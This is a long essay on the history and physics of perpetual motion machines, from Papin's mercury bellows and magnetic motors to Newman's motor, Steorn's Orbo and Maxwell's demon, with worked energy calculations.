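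Papin did write about a perpetual motion machine in 1685, but the opening of his *Observations of Dr Papin, Fellow of the Royal Society* describes a bellows full of mercury, which an anonymous Frenchman had proposed. That same year he also showed the Royal Society a drawing of a "perpetual fountain". As the Royal Society's *New engine for raising water* relates, he asked for witnesses to watch the fountain for a whole day, and the drawing appeared in print as a riddle. In January 1686 he revealed that a bellows circulated the water. Somebody may later have confused the fountain with the flask, but this is only a guess.

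The Frenchman's bellows was 40 inches long and stood upright on an axle, with a pipe leading to a separate vessel of mercury. The atmosphere can support only about 27 inches of mercury, as in a barometer, so the inventor expected the mercury in the bellows to sink, force the bellows open and leave an empty space, which would draw up more mercury through the pipe. The bellows would then become top-heavy, tip over, drain back into the vessel, close and swing upright again.

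Papin objected that the air pressed on the outside of the bellows with the full pressure of 27 inches of mercury. It could reach the inside only through the pipe, where 22 inches of mercury opposed it, leaving only five inches of pressure inside. He concluded that the bellows would sooner shut than open, and that without any trial "people may be sure that the thing can never do".

The inventor answered in the French journals. He had tried bellows with oil, mercury and water, and he pointed out that the lowest part of his machine bore the weight of 40 inches of mercury. In *Some Further Remarks on the Instrument Proposed By An Anonymous French Author* (1686), Papin accepted the experiments but rejected the inventor's conclusion. The bottom did bear 40 inches, but the middle bore 20 and the top none, so the average was 20. Adding the five inches from the atmosphere gave 25 inches inside against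 27 outside. The inventor had correctly found the pressure at the bottom but applied it to the whole bellows.

The inventor had also proposed a new arrangement, which Papin declined to discuss for lack of time. When the inventor proposed further additions, Papin replied in *An Answer of the Same to the Author of the Perpetual Motion* that he had undertaken only to show that the first device would fail. He wrote that he would scarcely have started if he had known that such a dispute could last so long. He told the inventor to consult the experts in Paris, who he was sure would agree with Boyle and Robert Hooke that the machine was a mistake.

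Papin's calculation explained well why one machine would fail, but his margin was only two inches. By his own account, the French design allowed a pipe of either 20 or 22 inches. With the shorter pipe, the atmosphere contributes seven inches instead of five, and the totals are equal at 27. A slightly longer bellows would then make the total for opening the larger one. The inventor therefore had some reason to think a small change could answer the objection, and Papin had not shown that it couldn't.

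The full-cycle argument that ruled out the mercury wheels does not depend on these measurements. Here it must also account for the atmosphere. The air pressure is steady and the bellows returns to its original volume, so the air supplies only as much energy when the bellows closes as it absorbed when the bellows opened. This holds for any length of bellows or pipe, and for any new arrangement in which the mercury and the bellows end each cycle in the state in which they started.

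## Magnetic motors

The full-cycle proof for gravity does not cover magnets, so an inventor who accepts it may still hope that a magnet can lift the weights. A magnet pulls without touching anything and seems no weaker after a day's work. Petrus Peregrinus (Pierre de Maricourt), a French scholar, proposed a perpetual motion machine driven by a magnet in 1269. He had seen many people exhaust themselves trying to build perpetual wheels, and he thought they failed because they overlooked the lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock.

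### A wheel and a ramp

Peregrinus describes his wheel in the last chapter of a letter on magnetism, which Project Gutenberg publishes in English. Slanting iron teeth, about a pea's width apart, line the inside of a light silver wheel, and a fixed arm holds a lodestone inside it. Peregrinus expected the lodestone's north pole to attract each tooth, the wheel's momentum to carry the tooth past that pole to the south pole, and the south pole to repel it. Museo Galileo's *Rota perpetui motus* calls this chapter the first extended treatise by a Western author on a perpetual motion device.

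Peregrinus knew that two lodestones attract or repel each other depending on which poles meet, and he applied this to the iron teeth. But plain iron has no fixed poles. It takes on whatever magnetisation the nearest pole induces, so both poles attract it, and the lodestone would pull each tooth back as it moved away. A failed model might not have changed his mind. Elsewhere in the letter he says that a round lodestone on pivots will turn with the heavens, and he tells anyone whose stone stays still to blame "your own lack of skill" rather than nature.

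The English clergyman John Wilkins helped to make a simpler device famous. He devoted a chapter of *Mathematical magick* (dated to 1648 in Van Dyck and Vermeir, 2014, *Varieties of Wonder*) to attempts at perpetual motion by "magnetical virtues". In this device, a magnet at the top of a ramp pulls an iron ball up the slope. Just before reaching the magnet, the ball is supposed to drop through a hole, roll down a second track to the foot of the ramp and start again.

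Suppose the ball has a mass of 20 grams and the ramp raises it 10 centimetres. Lifting it takes

*mgh* = 0.020 × 9.81 × 0.10 = 0.0196 joules,

so the magnet must supply at least that much on the way up. Let us say it supplies 0.0300 joules, and ignore friction.

| Stage | Work done by gravity | Work done by the magnet | Change in the ball's energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the ramp | −0.0196 J | +0.0300 J | +0.0104 J |
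| Through the hole and back to the start | +0.0196 J | −0.0300 J | −0.0104 J |
| Full circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The magnet still attracts the ball below the ramp, though the inventor assumes the fall back to the start takes no energy. Moving the ball away from the magnet to the start takes the whole 0.0300 joules, and the fall supplies only 0.0196. The other 0.0104 joules can come only from the speed the ball had at the top. If the ball could turn into the hole without losing any speed, it would reach the start with no energy left over. If it loses that speed against the edge of the hole, it gets stuck on the way back. A stronger magnet increases the shortfall, while one that supplies less than 0.0196 joules cannot get the ball up the ramp.

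An online video appears to show a ball making many circuits of such a ramp. Roland, St. Jules and Overduin (2022), in *Magnetic Perpetual Motion?*, asked whether a real ball could complete even one. At the foot of the ramp, the magnet must pull the ball up the slope harder than gravity pulls it down. The ball's fall must also release more energy than the ball needs to get away from the magnet. They calculated that no ramp can meet both requirements. We can see why without their formula. The magnet's pull is weakest at the foot, so if it is stronger than gravity's pull down the slope there, it is stronger all the way up. The magnet then gives the ball more energy on the climb than the fall releases, so the fall can't supply enough energy for the ball to get away.

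### The closed path

We can extend this result to any arrangement of permanent magnets whose magnetisation stays fixed. The magnets have a potential energy *U* that depends only on where they are and which way they point. When they move from one arrangement to another,

work done by the magnetic forces = *U*(start) − *U*(end).

After a full cycle every magnet is back in its place, so the potential energy *U* is the same as at the start and the magnetic forces have done no net work. The forces between fixed magnets are therefore conservative, like gravity, and adding more magnets to a wheel doesn't help.

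The iron ball differs slightly because its magnetisation changes as it moves. If the magnetisation depends only on the ball's position, so does the ball's energy, and the work around the circuit is still zero. In real iron the magnetisation lags a little behind the field, so the pull on the way out can differ from the pull on the way in, but the lag turns some of the ball's motion into heat.

Inventors often add an iron plate to shield the ball from the magnet at the right moment. A plate can do this, but the magnet also attracts the plate. Moving the plate in and out takes as much energy as the ball gains.

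A builder can get work from a magnet by changing its magnetisation. If he heats the magnet until it loses its magnetism just as the ball reaches the hole, the ball falls freely and returns with extra energy. But the magnet is no longer in its original state. Heating and remagnetising it takes at least as much energy as the ball gained.

With an electromagnet, the ramp can run continuously. The builder switches the current on to draw the ball up and off to let it fall. As the ball approaches, it induces a voltage that opposes the current, and the battery must do extra work to keep the current flowing. Michael Faraday showed in 1821 that even a steady current can drive a magnet round and round a wire. Magnetic forces can therefore do net work around a closed path when a current flows, and we must then count the energy from the battery.

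### Why the flaw is hard to find

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz still believed in perpetual motion in the early 1670s, and he studied a design with several magnets. According to *Project X*, Marc Bobro's essay in Daily Philosophy, Leibniz thought the invention "most ingenious and magnificent" but "eventually" found something lacking in its foundation. The middle magnet, which seemed to support the motion, destroyed it "by a malicious compensation".

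Bobro finds no clear sign that Leibniz built the machine, so Leibniz may have found the flaw by reasoning alone. He was right to suspect that the forces would cancel out, since a magnet that pulls a part forwards as it arrives will pull it back as it leaves. But he also worked on a design with balls and springs, and did not give up on perpetual motion until around 1674, after Christiaan Huygens had pointed him to newer works on mechanics.

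The flaw understandably took him time to find. Someone who doubts an overbalanced wheel can measure the height of each weight on a drawing, but a drawing of a magnetic motor shows only where the magnets are, not how hard they pull, and the pull changes very quickly with distance. Roland and colleagues calculated that a small magnet's pull on a steel ball falls with the seventh power of distance. They tested this by filming balls rolling towards a magnet, and their best fit was a power of 7.0. The fitted power rose to about 7.7, give or take 0.8, when they varied how much of the data they used.

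Under a seventh-power law, a one per cent error in distance changes the calculated force by about seven per cent, and a ten per cent error can roughly double it. Suppose our 20-gram ball climbs a ramp 20 centimetres long, with the magnet 5 centimetres beyond the top. The foot is five times as far from the magnet as the top is, so the pull is about 78,000 (5⁷) times stronger at the top. If the magnet can just move the ball at the foot, where gravity pulls it down the slope with 0.098 newtons, it would pull with about 7,700 newtons at the top, roughly the weight of a small car. The law fails close to a large magnet, so the real force would be lower, but nobody could estimate even its rough size from a drawing.

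A motor with many magnets is even harder to analyse, because each magnet acts on all the others and on every piece of iron nearby. Few people could add up these forces by hand for a full turn. A computer can do it, but a small rounding error may produce an energy surplus that could be mistaken for a real one. According to the University of Texas' *Does It Never Stop?!?*, wheels with permanent magnets became popular about two centuries ago, when manufactured magnets were first easy to buy. Inventors could then build far more arrangements than anyone was likely to analyse.

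### Measuring the power

The closed-box method avoids calculating these difficult forces, but the inventor can also make a mistake when measuring the energy that enters and leaves the box.

Electrical power at any moment is the voltage multiplied by the current. If both are steady, two ordinary meters are enough to measure it. Many magnetic motors switch their current on and off, so their average power has to be found by multiplying the voltage by the current at every instant and averaging the results. Suppose a machine applies 100-volt pulses to a 1,000-ohm resistor. Each pulse delivers 10 watts while it lasts, but if the pulses fill only a hundredth of the time, the average output is 0.1 watts. An inventor who reads 100 volts off an oscilloscope and overlooks the gaps between pulses will report 10 watts. If the battery is supplying 0.2 watts, he will think his machine is 5,000 per cent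 efficient, when its true efficiency is 50 per cent.

### Joseph Newman's machine

In 1980 Joseph Newman, a self-taught inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a patent on a motor that he said put out more energy than it took in. Batteries sent current through a large coil of copper wire, which turned a heavy permanent magnet. Newman denied that this was perpetual motion. He claimed that "gyroscopic" particles in the machine were turning some of its mass into energy, so that it had an internal supply, like a nuclear reactor. Nobody could check this by weighing the machine, because producing 100 watts for a year would reduce its mass by about 35 millionths of a gram. The dispute therefore depended on electrical measurements.

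Several engineers were persuaded. *Newman's Impossible Motor* (Marshall, 1984), a news article in *Science*, describes a test by one of them, Ralph Hartwell. He ran a small conventional motor on weak penlight batteries until it stopped, after about a minute. He then moved the batteries to Newman's smallest motor, which ran for between one and two hours. When he put them back in the conventional motor, it ran for about three minutes. A battery too weak for one motor can still run another that draws much less current, and dry batteries partly recover when the load is light. These effects could make it look as if Newman's motor had recharged the batteries. Hartwell had measured how long the motors ran, not how much energy they used.

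In 1983, two engineers from Mississippi State University, Karl Carlson and Donald Fitzgerald, tried to measure the machine's power. It kept breaking down, and the output appeared on their screen as a bright flash. From the most favourable traces, they estimated its efficiency at 55 to 76 per cent. They wrote that the output was definitely less than the input, but added that "further investigation is in order". Newman took this as a qualified endorsement.

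The patent office had rejected the application on principle, so when Newman sued, he at first had the better evidence. *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, recounts that the trial court appointed a special master to review the case. The master received several test reports that seemed to show an energy surplus, and an affidavit from a government expert who called the result "impossible". He found the evidence for a surplus "overwhelming" and saw no factual evidence against it. The trial judge did not adopt this finding and in 1985 ordered Newman to hand over a machine for testing.

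The National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, tested it between March and June 1986. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, explain that the machine switched its battery on and off 24 times in each turn. The highest peaks were about ten times the effective voltage or current, as in the example of the 100-volt pulses, so many instruments would have given wrong readings. The team measured the power from the batteries with two different wattmeters. To measure the output power, they connected resistors across the coil and used three methods, one of which relied on a small heater whose temperature shows the average power whatever the shape of the pulses.

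The machine's output power never reached its input power in any of 77 measurements. Raw efficiencies ranged from 27 to 77 per cent, and the machine lost 2.2 to 4.9 watts. Two of the methods used to measure output overestimated it, and after correction the highest efficiency was 67 ± 6 per cent. Efficiency also varied because sparks burned the tape on the rotating switch, so the team kept replacing the tape to let the machine perform as well as it could.

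Newman's main witness at the trial was Roger Hastings, a physicist who had tested the motors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988) records that he wanted to count more as output, including heat from the coil and friction in the bearings. On that definition every motor is 100 per cent efficient, because all the energy put in comes out in some form. Any surplus had to come from something else, and Hastings pointed to "back spikes", bursts of high-frequency current that he thought might be recharging the batteries. Newman's lawyer argued that the bureau had missed this energy because it had grounded the machine and filtered out the spikes.

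The bureau's checks answer much of this objection. Hebner and colleagues found that the input power above the filter's cut-off was less than three per cent of the power below it, while the machine was losing at least 23 per cent. The filter also made the measured input slightly too low, which favoured Newman. They then multiplied the battery's nearly constant voltage by the average current. Current flowing back into the battery would have lowered that average, but the result was close to the wattmeter reading. They also confirmed that net power flowed out of the battery.

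The judge had other reasons to discount the objection. Newman had grounded the machine himself when he set it up at the laboratory. Robert Hebner, who led the tests, had asked Newman where to measure the output, but Newman's lawyer had advised him not to answer. The lawyer had earlier sent pages from Newman's book that showed useful output across the coil, where the bureau measured it. Newman did not object to the test plan, and he sent nobody to watch in three months. His patent application had not mentioned recharging, and Hastings did not link the spikes to longer battery life until the trial. Like the inventor with the weighted bars, Newman's side had named a new source for the surplus after somebody examined the original one.

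The judge ruled against Newman in 1988. He accepted that the machine might run longer on dry batteries than other motors, which "may or may not be comparable", but Newman had not shown the surplus of energy he claimed. Newman appealed, arguing that the tests were improper and unfair, and lost again in 1989.

The bureau had tested one machine, and the court had not asked it to examine Newman's theory. Its measurements showed that this machine produced no surplus energy, but they did not identify the flaw in the reasoning behind it or cover later models. In a foreword, the bureau's director, Ernest Ambler, added that no device could violate the conservation of energy. He had to rely on the law for this claim, because measurements of one motor could not establish it.

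### Steorn's Orbo

In August 2006 Steorn, a small company in Dublin, advertised in *The Economist* that it had a technology for "free, clean and constant energy" and asked experts to form a jury to examine it, according to the jury's statement in Free Energy Truth's *Steorn Jury Anomalies & Unanswered Questions* (2009). Steorn called the technology Orbo and said it depended on magnetism. A public demonstration in London in 2007 failed, and Gizmodo reports that Steorn blamed heat from the camera lights.

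Silicon Republic's *Steorn's free energy device rejected* quotes Steorn's chief executive, Seán McCarthy, as saying in 2007 that the law of conservation of energy was missing one variable, time. The law already covers time, since it states that the total energy later is the same as the total energy now, and it applies to changing magnets as well as fixed ones. McCarthy's remark would carry some weight against the closed-path argument, which, unlike the law, assumes that the magnetic forces depend only on position. If the magnetisation lags, the force at a given place can also depend on when the magnet gets there.

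Ahlstrom reports in *Irish 'energy for nothing' gizmo fails jury vetting* that Steorn engaged 22 scientists and engineers in February 2007. Their chair was Ian MacDonald, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Alberta. In June 2009 they announced unanimously that "Steorn's attempts to demonstrate the claim have not shown the production of energy", and stopped work.

The statement gave no test design or measurements, so outsiders could not check it as they can the figures for Newman's machine. The headlines also went further than the statement. The jurors had waited two years for a demonstration of surplus energy and had not seen one, but they had not declared Orbo impossible or found a fault in it. When readers asked why the jury's website did not list 22 names, MacDonald replied that some members had dropped out, in a message reproduced in Free Energy Truth's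 *Steorn Jury Shock* (2009). By "unanimous" he meant that nobody who was still a member and following events had disagreed.

McCarthy told Ahlstrom that he disputed the verdict and would begin licensing the technology before the end of the year. Steorn also said it had solved the key technical problems during 2009, which implied the jury had judged an out-of-date version. NZ Skeptics' *The Calm after the Steorn* (2024) notes that the company had already been taking investors' money for years, and that the verdict did not stop it.

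In 2015 Steorn advertised a USB charger for €1,200 and a phone that would never need recharging (The NESS, 2015). A buyer could test the phone without a wattmeter or any knowledge of magnets by checking whether it ran longer than its battery alone could power it.

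## What entitles a physicist to reject a machine unexamined

Ernest Ambler's laboratory had tested one of Joseph Newman's motors, but Ambler ruled out every device that would violate the conservation of energy, including those nobody had built. Physicists do this routinely. To see whether they are entitled to, we can write out their argument as four premises:

1. The law holds.
2. It covers this kind of system.
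3. The count at the system boundary includes every energy source.
4. The claimed result would break the law.

If all four are true, the machine cannot do what its inventor claims. The physicist can apply the argument without a drawing of the machine, but she needs to know what the machine is supposed to do and what might be supplying it.

A physicist should be no more confident in the argument than in its weakest premise. Suppose she is almost certain of the law but only 95 per cent sure that she has found every energy source. Then the argument justifies at most 95 per cent confidence that the machine will fail. She may have other reasons to expect failure, but she would have to state and defend them separately.

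The fourth premise is easy to misjudge. A household heat pump may deliver five units of heat for each unit of electricity, which sounds like perpetual motion. It breaks no law, because the other four units come from the air outside. Anorlunda mentions a common design that goes further and uses a heat pump to drive a heat engine. The engine is supposed to power the pump and have energy to spare. If the pump moves heat from a temperature *T*₁ to a higher one *T*₂, both in kelvin, the second law sets these limits:

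heat per unit of electricity ≤ *T*₂/(*T*₂ − *T*₁)

electricity per unit of heat ≤ (*T*₂ − *T*₁)/*T*₂

The limits on a heat pump's output and a heat engine's efficiency multiply to exactly 1. Between 0 and 60 degrees Celsius, a perfect pump turns one kilowatt-hour of electricity into 5.55 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a perfect engine turns that heat back into one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Any surplus electricity would break the second law of thermodynamics, but the pump's fivefold output of heat does not.

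### Why physicists trust the law

The record of failed machines is the evidence inventors hear about most. Verance (1916) devoted chapters to designs that used weights, water, siphons, magnets and capillary attraction, and shorter ones to liquid air and radium. The variety of the failures matters more than their number, because a hundred copies of Bhaskara's wheel test only one idea. But an inventor can reply that the next machine might still work, just as black swans turned up after people had seen only white ones.

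Measurements provide better evidence, because they test whether the energy adds up. In the 1840s James Joule, an English brewer and physicist, used falling weights to turn paddles in water and measured how much the water warmed. He also tried mercury and iron plates that rubbed together. In 1850 he reported that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took between 772 and 775 foot-pounds of work, whichever material he used. If friction could create or destroy energy, there would be no reason to expect these figures to agree.

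Other measurements seemed at first to count against the law. In the 1920s physicists established that electrons emitted by radioactive nuclei usually carried less energy than the nuclei had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up strict conservation of energy in such decays. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy, and experimenters detected the particle in 1956.

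Physicists can also derive the law from something more basic, the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time. Suppose gravity were slightly stronger on Tuesdays, so that *g* was 9.91 instead of 9.81. We could lift a 1 kg weight 10 metres on Monday, lower it on Tuesday, and gain one joule every week. Emmy Noether, a German mathematician, proved the general connection in 1918. For a particle that moves along a line with speed *v* and acceleration *a*, in a potential energy *U* that may depend on both position *x* and time *t*, the proof is short:

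*E* = ½*mv*² + *U*(*x*, *t*)

d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*ma* + ∂*U*/∂*x*) + ∂*U*/∂*t* = ∂*U*/∂*t*

The bracket is zero because the force *ma* equals −∂*U*/∂*x*. If the potential energy at each place does not change with time, ∂*U*/∂*t* is zero too, and the total energy *E* stays constant.

Anorlunda's claim that Noether's theorem leaves "no wiggle room" for a challenge to the conservation of energy is a little too strong. The theorem shows that we can be as sure of conservation as we are that the laws of physics stay the same over time. Our evidence for that is observational, such as light from distant galaxies showing that atoms there behaved like ours billions of years ago. The theorem also doesn't give a fixed total energy for an expanding universe, where light loses energy as its wavelength stretches, but this limit on the law doesn't matter for an inventor's machine on a bench.

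Most inventors have a further problem because they build their machines from ordinary parts. In *Cat-Belling Problems*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) recalls a man on a 1996 mailing list who had designed a spaceship drive that pushed nothing backwards, which would violate conservation of momentum (mass times velocity). Small masses circled inside a ring, moving faster on one side, and he expected the difference in speed to produce thrust. Others pointed out that speeding the masses up and slowing them down would cancel the thrust. He replied that he had added secret "compensators" and that his spreadsheet showed a net thrust.

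Yudkowsky argues that the spreadsheet must have contained a mistake, even though nobody else had seen it. In known physics every interaction conserves momentum, so a correct model of ordinary parts must show no change in total momentum. An inventor who claims to have found new physics, and has a prototype that others can test, could be right. But one who relies on ordinary gears has already accepted the laws that rule out his result. A physicist can therefore reject his calculation without being certain that those laws are the final truth about nature.

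A physicist can also use the law to work out where to look for the flaw. Yudkowsky reprints an email in which Carl Feynman, Richard's son, recalls going through the plans for a machine meant to run a generator on heat from the air. Its backers had built half of it, which worked as far as they could test it. In the other half, he and his father found a "heat exchanger" that would take in warm refrigerant and cool air and put out hot refrigerant and cold air. Heat would have had to flow from the cooler substance to the warmer one by itself. Carl was writing from childhood memory and had not checked the details.

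### The Paris Academy's refusal

In 1775, about 70 years before anyone stated the conservation of energy as a general law, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining perpetual motion machines. According to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, the Academy was responding to a paper in which a valet named de la Frainaye claimed to square the circle, that is, to construct a square of exactly the same area as a circle with ruler and compasses. He had treated the square root of a quantity as an eighth of it. On 3 May the Academy voted to accept no more papers on the problem. The minute that Jacob quotes mentions only the circle, but she and the mathematician E. W. Hobson, in a passage on Quotewise, both report that the ban also covered perpetual motion.

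The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686, and it published four reasons for refusing more. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that a related construction was impossible. In seventy years, the members had learned that criticism did not change authors' minds. There was also a rumour of a large reward for a solution, and the obsession had ruined families. Jacob thinks the Academy overstated the harm, because she found barely ten unreasonable people among about 150 authors. But the members were right that criticism often failed. Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, promised nearly 3,000 gold louis to anyone who refuted his solution. An academician refuted it in 1727, and Mathulon paid only when a court made him.

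Gregory's and Newton's work was evidence that nobody could square the circle, whereas the rumour of a reward was only a reason to stop reading papers about it. The Academy could have good practical reasons to stop without proving the problem impossible, and it knew that it had no proof. According to its volume for 1701, geometers would long ago have called the problem impossible if they had been willing to settle for strong likelihood. Ferdinand Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882.

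The Academy argued against perpetual motion from mechanics, saying that even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. Others reasoned similarly before the 1840s. *Perpetual Movement*, an entry in an early edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, held that when bodies act on one another, any gain of motion in one direction comes with an equal gain in the opposite one. In a lecture printed in 1806, the English chemist William Wollaston measured a moving body's force by the square of the velocity it could produce, and said that perpetual motion was inconsistent with this measure. Apart from a factor of a half, he was using what we now call kinetic energy.

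These principles covered weights, levers and falling water, so the academicians had good grounds for rejecting most of the designs they were likely to receive. They had much weaker grounds for rejecting a machine that used heat, magnetism or chemical change. In 1800 the Italian physicist Alessandro Volta announced the first battery, and he described its current as a perpetual motion of the electric fluid. The battery was consuming its zinc, but nobody could have deduced that from the mechanics of 1775. An academy that refused to look at anything called perpetual motion would have missed one of the most important inventions of the age. The Academy's successor did look at the battery, which Volta demonstrated to its members in 1801.

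The Academy's refusal was therefore a reasonable response to more designs with wheels and weights, but less reasonable as a permanent rule for everything called a perpetual motion machine. According to the textbook *From the Heat phenomena*, leading institutions in other countries later made similar decisions. Mills relates that the Royal Society in London continued to receive designs from clergymen and shoemakers, some of whom also enclosed a method for finding longitude at sea. In 1888 its secretary was still writing letters to correct the "widespread delusion" that it offered a prize for perpetual motion.

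### The demand for a working model

A patent office cannot just stop reading an application, because the applicant is entitled to a decision. Anorlunda says that patent offices around the world have special rules for perpetual motion, because they receive many such applications and find the internal details hard to analyse. The United States office tells its examiners that applicants do not ordinarily need a model to show that a device works, except in cases of perpetual motion. The British office treats a machine that clearly contradicts well-established physical laws as having no industrial application, which a patent requires.

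Asking for a model spares the examiner from having to find the flaw. An examiner who had asked to see Charles Schirrmeister's wheel run in 1886 would not have needed an opinion about its springs. The rule also gives the inventor a way to win even if he cannot argue about thermodynamics.

Even if a model runs, the examiner still has to rule out a hidden energy source. Suppose a display wheel loses a thousandth of a watt to friction. A kilogram of lithium batteries can hold about 900,000 joules, which would keep the wheel turning for about 28 years if the batteries did not lose charge on their own. If the wheel had to deliver 100 watts, the same batteries would last two and a half hours. The examiner will therefore learn more by making the machine do heavy work for a day than by watching it turn for a year.

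### Machines that did run

Some machines that their makers called perpetual motions ran for years. Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor who lived in England, made one of the earliest. The Royal Society's catalogue entry *Perpetual motion machine* describes a drawing of it sent to the mathematician Henry Briggs in June 1604. Drebbel later showed such a machine to King James I. In *Perpetuum mobile in action*, SantaColoma (2012) describes a replica that worked on his shelf for about two years. It contains a sphere of trapped air. Changes in temperature or weather create a pressure difference between the inside and outside of the sphere, which Drebbel used to drive clockwork.

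In the 1760s James Cox, a London jeweller, built a clock around a barometer that held 68 kilograms of mercury. Changes in air pressure moved the mercury, which wound the clock. Cox claimed it was a true perpetual motion machine, according to WordDisk's *Cox's timepiece*. A contemporary was closer to the truth in comparing it to a water wheel, as the University of Houston's account notes. The sun warms the air, causing both the pressure changes and the winds that turn a windmill. A similar clock at the University of Otago in New Zealand has run without winding since 1864, according to *The Beverly Clock*. It uses a cubic foot of air in a sealed box.

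A clock needs so little energy that nobody would notice the energy coming in. Lifting a one-pound weight by an inch takes about 0.11 joules. If the air lifted the weight that far once a day, it would supply just over a millionth of a watt on average.

A physicist who had checked that nobody was winding Cox's clock and that it contained no spring that could run for so long might have predicted that it would soon stop. She would have been wrong. The law was true and applied to clocks, but her third premise was false because she had left out changes in air pressure. In 1604 hardly anyone could have got this premise right for Drebbel's machine, since Evangelista Torricelli did not make the first barometer until the 1640s. Radium caused a similar puzzle in 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a gram of it gave off about 100 calories of heat an hour with no visible change. The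 energy came from inside the atomic nuclei.

From the conservation of energy alone, a physicist can conclude only that a machine will stop unless something supplies it with energy. She can reject an inventor's claim that his machine gets work from nothing without examining it, but to predict that it will stop, she must also rule out an energy supply, and for that she may have to look. Carl Feynman remembers that at a demonstration around 1970, his father noticed an electric cord running from the back of the machine to the wall.

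David Jones made his "perpetual motion" wheels as difficult to inspect as he could. The Royal Society's *'Perpetual motion machine'*, a picture-library entry, describes his first wheel, which he made at the request of *New Scientist*. It turned in a perspex-lined frame, with three metal boxes fixed inside the tyre.

If a machine keeps running when the argument implies that it should stop, at least one of the four premises must be false. The engineers who reportedly believed in Jones's wheels gave up the law and kept the third premise, that they had found every energy source. They should have given up the third premise instead, because their evidence for it came from looking through a window at a machine that Jones had designed to mislead them, while the evidence for the law came from thousands of measurements that had nothing to do with him.

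Jones left his friend Martyn Poliakoff, a chemist, an envelope containing the answer. Brooke (2017), in *Keeping schtum*, reports that Poliakoff opened it in front of a BBC film crew and struggled to make sense of the details. Mills adds that the wheel may need an occasional nudge to keep it going. Even with the solution in hand, Poliakoff could not yet explain how the wheel worked, but he had no reason to wonder whether it ran without a source of energy.

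### Maxwell's demon and Feynman's ratchet

Physicists have argued since the nineteenth century about a machine known as Maxwell's demon. They agree that it would fail but still disagree about why. In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a door between two boxes of gas at the same temperature. The being opens the door to let fast molecules into one box and slow molecules into the other. One box becomes hotter and the other colder, and an engine could run on the difference. If the demon needed no supply of its own, this would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

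The demon casts doubt on the second premise, that the law covers this kind of system. The second law describes what enormous numbers of molecules do together. A few molecules can carry heat from the colder gas to the hotter one by chance, and the demon would collect these exceptions. We therefore can't assume that what we learned from steam engines applies to the demon.

In his *Lectures on Physics*, Feynman analysed a mechanical version. An axle has small vanes at one end, which gas molecules strike at random, and a ratchet at the other. The ratchet is a toothed wheel with a spring-loaded catch that lets it turn only forwards. It looks as if the blows should turn the axle one way and slowly lift a weight.

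Feynman's diagnosis is that the catch is warm too. Its own random motion sometimes lifts it off the wheel, which can then slip back. If lifting the catch over a tooth takes an energy ε, the chance that the vanes have enough energy to do it at a given moment is proportional to

e^(−ε/*kT*),

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The chance that the catch lifts by itself has the same form. When the vanes and the catch are at the same temperature, the wheel therefore slips back as often as it advances. If the catch is colder, the wheel does turn, but it is then an ordinary heat engine.

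Feynman also argued that this engine could reach the highest efficiency the second law allows. In 1996 the physicists Juan Parrondo and Pep Español objected that it could not, because the ratchet touches the hot gas and the cold catch at the same time, so heat leaks between them. The mistake they found in Feynman's famous analysis gave no reason to expect the ratchet to run at a single temperature.

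The demon's failure has been harder to explain. In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box that contains one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition towards the empty half. As the molecule pushes, it takes in heat from the walls and does work:

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* from *V*/2 to *V* = *kT* ln 2.

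At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon can repeat the cycle, so it seems to turn heat at one temperature entirely into work. Szilard concluded that locating the molecule must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Around 1950 the French physicist Léon Brillouin gave a reason. The demon needs a torch to see the molecule, because the thermal glow inside a box at one temperature is the same in every direction. The torch creates more entropy than the demon can remove.

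Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information, such as a record of "left" or "right", must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. His colleague Charles Bennett later argued that the demon's measurement need not release any minimum amount of heat, so Szilard and Brillouin had blamed the wrong step. But the demon must remember the result, and it has not completed a cycle until its memory is blank again. Erasing the memory uses up all the work that the molecule did. On this account, people had forgotten that the demon's memory must be reset, just as the inventors of overbalanced wheels forgot that the weights must be lifted back into position.

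The philosophers of physics Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, argued that none of these explanations works. They asked whether the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, covered by the second law. If they do, the demon fails, but only because the explanation assumed the second law, and the discussion of information adds nothing. If they do not, anyone defending the explanation needs a new physical principle that rules out the demon, and evidence for it that does not depend on the second law. In *Maxwell demon*, Norton says the usual account rests on either "question begging or groundless supposition".

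Norton also thinks that the reasoning is circular. Its defenders assume that the second law holds, work out how much entropy processing information must create for it to hold, and then use that entropy to explain why it holds. He adds that many proposed demons do not seem to process information at all; Feynman's ratchet, for example, has no memory to erase.

In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bub (2002) replied that Earman and Norton were mistaken and defended Bennett's view that destroying information must dissipate heat, while acquiring it need not. Bennett thought Earman and Norton's objection was the best of the objections. He accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still helped to explain the demon's failure.

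Bennett's reply defends the diagnosis well. An explanation can take a law for granted and still show where in the cycle the machine loses its apparent gain, as the table for the overbalanced wheel did. But the reply will not persuade someone who doubts that the second law covers the demon, because that person will doubt Landauer's principle for the same reason.

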